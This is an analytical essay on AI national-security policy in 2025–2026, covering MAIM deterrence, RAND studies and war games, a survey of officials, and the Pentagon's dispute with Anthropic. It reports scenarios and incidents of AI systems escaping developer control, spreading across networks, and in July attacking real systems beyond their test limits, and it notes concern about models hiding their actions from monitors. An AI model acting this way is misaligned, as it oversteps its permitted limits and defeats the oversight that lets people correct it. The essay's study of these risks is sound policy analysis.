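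Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. If governments still misunderstand each other, a rival would learn from early and limited sabotage that it had gone too far.

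This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the one about observation. A vague threat can deter when both sides can see what happened, as when a grid fails, but it is less useful when neither knows how close the other is to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes a mistaken suspicion more dangerous.

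### Whether sabotage works, and what it might start

Critics also think *s* is low. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could rebuild its data centres, put them underground or spread a training run over many sites. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, America and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

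Sabotage is worth less if it only delays the rival's success than if it prevents it. If a delay saves 20 of the 100 points at stake, an even chance of causing one is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 points, well below the cost.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that the supply of the best chips would be easy to interrupt. A country could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money away from research. They are probably right about the near term, but a state that expects sabotage has good reason to start protecting itself now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only ballistic missiles would be left as a threat.

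Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question whether such a threat is believable. As Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and the side that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. Meanwhile, both would watch each other with near-paranoia, in what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They add that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would if it were sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

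Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even if a government carries on despite them, by pushing it towards less risky methods and forcing it to spend on protection. This is a considerable retreat, because MAIM was originally meant to deter states from bidding for dominance, and by this argument it may only slow them down.

On escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They compare such sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy review that left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and suggest that this could deter China from sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same threat to show that vague red lines work. If the threat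 deters attacks on the power grid, it presumably deters attacks on data centres too, which weakens MAIM.

Delaney later estimated the odds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that America will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These inputs are one person's guesses, but a one-in-four chance is too low to base a peace plan on and still justifies preparing for a crisis.

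### RAND and the locks on the door

RAND has mostly started with that preparation. Its researchers tend to describe a problem and test how officials would respond before recommending a strategy. They also disagree with one another in print. Gifts from Open Philanthropy and other donors have helped fund the research.

Their best-known early work, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines how attackers might steal a trained model. It identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. These range from tricking an employee to seizing a site by military force. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had co-written the interim version in 2023.

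The report also sorts attackers by skill and resources and defines five security levels to match. A company at level 1 should stop amateurs, and one at level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most insiders. One at level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The scale gives officials and companies a common way to say which attackers a company is secure against.

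It also exposes a choice that MAIM leaves unclear. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work should not want companies to reach level 5, because rivals must be able to see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. But if China can sabotage a company, it can probably steal from it too. The case for stronger security is easy for anyone who doubts that sabotage would keep the peace.

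### Five problems for the Senate

Three weeks after "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Jim Mitre, who leads RAND's work on global and emerging risks, testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Mitre (2025) then divided the danger into five problems in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*.

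| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A "wonder weapon" gives its first owner a decisive advantage | AI finds so many flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that one strike disables them |
| AGI shifts the balance of power | Armies adopt it widely, and forces that used to be able to hide no longer can |
| AGI helps non-experts build dangerous weapons | A "malicious mentor" explains each step to a novice |
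| AGI acts on its own | A system skilled at programming escapes its developer's computers and operates across the internet |
| The race itself causes instability | Rivals seek superiority, as in the nuclear arms race, and provoke the conflict they meant to deter |

The first, second and fifth problems are about competition between states. The third is what Gladstone called weaponisation, and the fourth is loss of control. Listing them together makes it harder to treat beating China as the whole task, because a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would worsen the instability in the last row.

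Mitre told senators that officials should understand the technology, experiment with its military uses and plan for emergencies, including a loss of control and a Chinese lead. He did not urge either racing or stopping. The experiments carry some risk, because he wanted them to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon. If Beijing learned of that search, it would have reason to begin its own, which could start a security dilemma.

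### The day after AGI

RAND's exercises show what such an emergency might look like from inside the White House. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours. Players acted as the National Security Council's principals (the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president in a crisis), and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

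The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

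The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. Because America could hardly do both, Smith and colleagues stress the ability to trace an attack quickly. The players in all four runs also thought it would be useful to set up a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI beforehand.

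Players also found that the government lacked many of the tools they wanted to use. They wanted to shut down only the infected machines, but did not know which ones were infected or how to make their owners comply. They asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, most of whom work for private companies. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

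The exercise is good evidence of gaps in planning but weaker evidence of how officials think. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players also learned in the second turn that AI was to blame. Without being told, real officials might spend that week, or much longer, preparing to fight China.

That also matters for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. But a government whose data centres fail mysteriously must decide whether the cause is an accident, a rogue system or a foreign attack, and these players treated a large Chinese cyberattack as war. A corrupted training run would be far less provocative than 26 deaths, but the higher steps on the escalation ladder would not be.

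### From preparing for a crisis to a strategy

Other RAND work extends the same approach. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) want the government to prepare for an AI crisis that could overturn a president's plans, as the attacks of September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine did. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also jointly commissioned papers on how the race could destabilise relations with China, published as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

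Several RAND authors reject the race narrative. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes competition with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and criticises the belief in security circles that the first country to reach AGI will win. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) counts the harm from accidents and misuse against a country's gains from AI, so managing risk well helps a country compete. This argument is useful with officials who care more about beating China than about safety.

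Mazarr's alternative is the furthest from MAIM. He wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure much harder to disable, partly by hiding and dispersing its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mueller and Mazarr also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM, so these proposals are not independent support for that critique.

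MAIM requires states to stay vulnerable to sabotage, whereas Mazarr wants them to become resilient. The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, none of which would let one country disarm another, so there would never be a good moment to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, hidden data centres would be frightening, because neither side could see the leap coming or interrupt it. Mazarr wants better intelligence to prevent such surprises, but China can also hide its data centres.

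The two approaches also treat loss of control differently. Hendrycks and his co-authors would threaten the riskiest work directly, at home and abroad. Mazarr includes research on control in his programme and wants early warning of dangerous systems, while Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy does not try to restrict the pace of AI. Backup systems and secure networks would help a country survive a limited failure like the one in RAND's exercise, but they offer much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody can contain.

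## What security officials believe and have done, 2025 to 2026

RAND's exercises involved 17 current or former officials. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people about their own beliefs between 30 April and 15 July. The survey was done for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and published in September 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the American government, and nearly half of those had served in the Pentagon.

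The Institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. This produced a convenience sample, and people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. In October 2025 it had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

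### A third, give or take

The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. The Institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly says that 33 per cent of respondents expect this to happen. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent.

It is unclear how serious an event the respondents had in mind. "Outside human control" could cover an escape that engineers end within an hour, although the press release adds that there would be no way to regain control. Most respondents put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people by 2050 below 5 per cent, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1 per cent. Many of them must therefore either expect a loss of control that people survive or have given inconsistent answers without checking them against each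 other.

The survey's most quoted result is that 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept in exchange for leadership in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so that is about 34 people, or 31 per cent of the whole sample. About a quarter of those asked for a limit said they were too uncertain to name one. The result is still striking, but it doesn't show that most security officials think the risk is already too high.

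Respondents worried most about adversaries misusing AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Asked for the top three threats from AI to national security, 72 per cent included such misuse, while only 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint that security officials find it easiest to picture a human enemy, though when asked directly, the same respondents gave loss of control a substantial chance. Many also seem to share the worry about an arms race. Fifty-four per cent expect AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 per cent expect it to reduce that risk.

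### The Pentagon chooses speed

Over the same period, the government pushed to speed up the development and use of AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, it calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. The plan remains the basis of policy, and a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists it first among the president's achievements in AI.

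In January 2026 the Pentagon published its own strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. If the Pentagon meant this, its planners had heard of the problem and decided that moving too slowly was the greater risk. But the word could also mean agreement between offices, so the sentence is weak evidence of how they think about loss of control.

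That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, wanted to keep its bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

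In the Institute's survey, majorities supported similar limits, with 56 per cent in favour of a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation and 52 per cent in favour of a ban on AI in mass surveillance. But someone can support such a rule and still think that Congress or the president, rather than a supplier, should make it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13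 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. By 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and it expected to move the rest that month.

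### Control, on the government's terms

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a system they depend on without government approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz, both former security officials, connect these terms to the dispute with Anthropic.

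Safety campaigners could have written several of the memorandum's other provisions. Agencies must test AI systems, fund research on making them controllable, and help willing companies guard their models and data centres. That help can include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and staging mock attacks. Gladstone had called for this kind of protection in its second report, and RAND had explained why it was needed in its work on model weights.

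The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That ability would help with a model that malfunctions, but much less with one that hides what it is doing, which is the main worry of people who fear loss of control.

Reviewers disagreed about how much had changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Horowitz found more continuity than change from the Biden policy that the memorandum replaced, though he asked whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the parts about responsibility. Nguyen argued that the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The written policy supports him, but the safeguards are harder to see in practice. The Pentagon had until 3 September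 to revise its rules on autonomous weapons, and no revised version seems to have become public by early December. A classified annex was due at the same time, so outsiders can see only part of the policy.

### The June order on foreign access

Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, according to Kahn (2026), and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

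Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, as Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, by former State Department legal adviser Brian Egan (2026), discusses the order's legal basis and describes the controls as unprecedented.

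The US government had built its AI export controls mainly to hold back China. Now it used export powers to stop an American company from serving customers in every other country, including allies. For three years, people like the Harris brothers had argued that the government needed a way to halt a dangerous model quickly, and this order showed it already had one. But officials used it without publishing a standard or explaining what would satisfy them, so other companies could learn little about how to make a model safe enough to release.

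The order no longer keeps this family of models off the market. Anthropic's successor model, Fable 5.2, was publicly available in November. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the company supported the administration again after a "kerfuffle". The Pentagon disagreed and continued to treat Anthropic as a risk.

### From "doom loop" to broken codes

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned in a post that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered it on 10 September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael called such fears a "doom loop" and grouped them with fears of data centres and of change. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and work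 with the government could reduce the harms.

Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and runs much of the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI, so his opinion matters more to policy than most others in the survey. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners had set dates for the next steps.

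Officials responded very differently to a warning about cryptography. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They had told the American government first and are keeping the details secret. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the companies say are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the Americans, *The Record* reported. Neither the British agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public.

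This is close to what the campaigners of 2021 had hoped for. Companies found a danger, took it privately to security officials and saw them act on it. But the danger concerned broken codes, which the National Security Agency has dealt with throughout its history.

### Did security framing cause the acceleration?

Critics of security framing can cite much of this record. The framing was part of the case for the 2022 export controls, and it accustomed officials to think of AI as a contest with China. Companies then cited that contest to oppose safety rules that many campaigners wanted. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements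 warning that America was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead. In its advice to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer describes all these cases.

Some of the people most worried about AI also made the argument. Amodei called for tighter export controls because China might build powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that democracies use a lead in AI to offer other countries a choice between sharing the benefits and facing a stronger military. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. Eighteen months after the essay, his company was designated a supply chain risk.

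There is also some evidence that the Action Plan hurt cooperation. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the effect critics of the race narrative had predicted.

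The timing weakens the critics' case, however. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Defense Secretary Mark Esper asked technology companies for help against China in 2019. The Pentagon's request for AI funding had more than doubled by 2024, the year of Gladstone's first report and Aschenbrenner's essay, so neither text can have caused the increase. Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials is the best counterexample, since OpenAI was founded partly out of concern about AGI, though he was asking for money.

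The beliefs of the people in charge are a bigger problem for the critics. If fear of losing a race to AGI drove the acceleration, the officials leading it should expect AGI soon. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. Someone who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate forever would be unlikely to want to sell chips to a rival country.

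The Biden and Trump policies therefore need different explanations. Fear of AGI probably helped produce the Biden administration's effort to hold China back. Under Trump, commercial ambition, the wish for a stronger military and dislike of regulation would very likely have produced most of the acceleration even without people worried about catastrophe. The race narrative made it easier to defend that policy and harder to propose restraint. Some campaigners strengthened the narrative and share responsibility for that effect, but companies had more influence and far more money.

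The order of events can rule out some causes, as it does for the Pentagon's earlier budget requests, but it can't show what would have happened without the campaign. The campaign's effect is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which made officials both more worried about AI and keener to buy it. The gap between the survey and the policy doesn't prove that officials ignored their own beliefs, because the survey includes both current and former staff, most of whom do not set policy for Hegseth or Trump.

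### Which dangers moved agencies

The public record gives a rough idea of what officials acted on quickly in 2026.

| Event | Official response | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 26 February | Hegseth declares Claude a supply chain risk, 3 March | 5 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Commerce Department bars foreign access, 12 June | 3 days |
| OpenAI discloses that a model under test attacked another company's systems, 21 July | House subcommittee asks OpenAI for a briefing, 3 August | 13 days |
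| Coxon warns of extinction, early September | Michael dismisses the fear, 10 September | A few days |

The July case is the most informative because it involved a real but limited loss of control. In several incidents in July and August, AI models went beyond the limits of their tests and acted against real systems. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The House request came from the cybersecurity subcommittee, so officials treated the loss of control mainly as a hacking case. The executive branch announced nothing comparable to the June order.

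Agencies did act faster on concrete threats, but partly because they already had the power to do so. The Commerce Department had export controls and the Pentagon had procurement law, so each could act within days. No agency has an equivalent power over a model that escapes its developer. Respondents to the Institute's survey complained that the government had no process for deciding what to do if a warning sign of lost control appeared. Even an official who took the July incidents seriously might have been able to do little more than ask for a briefing.
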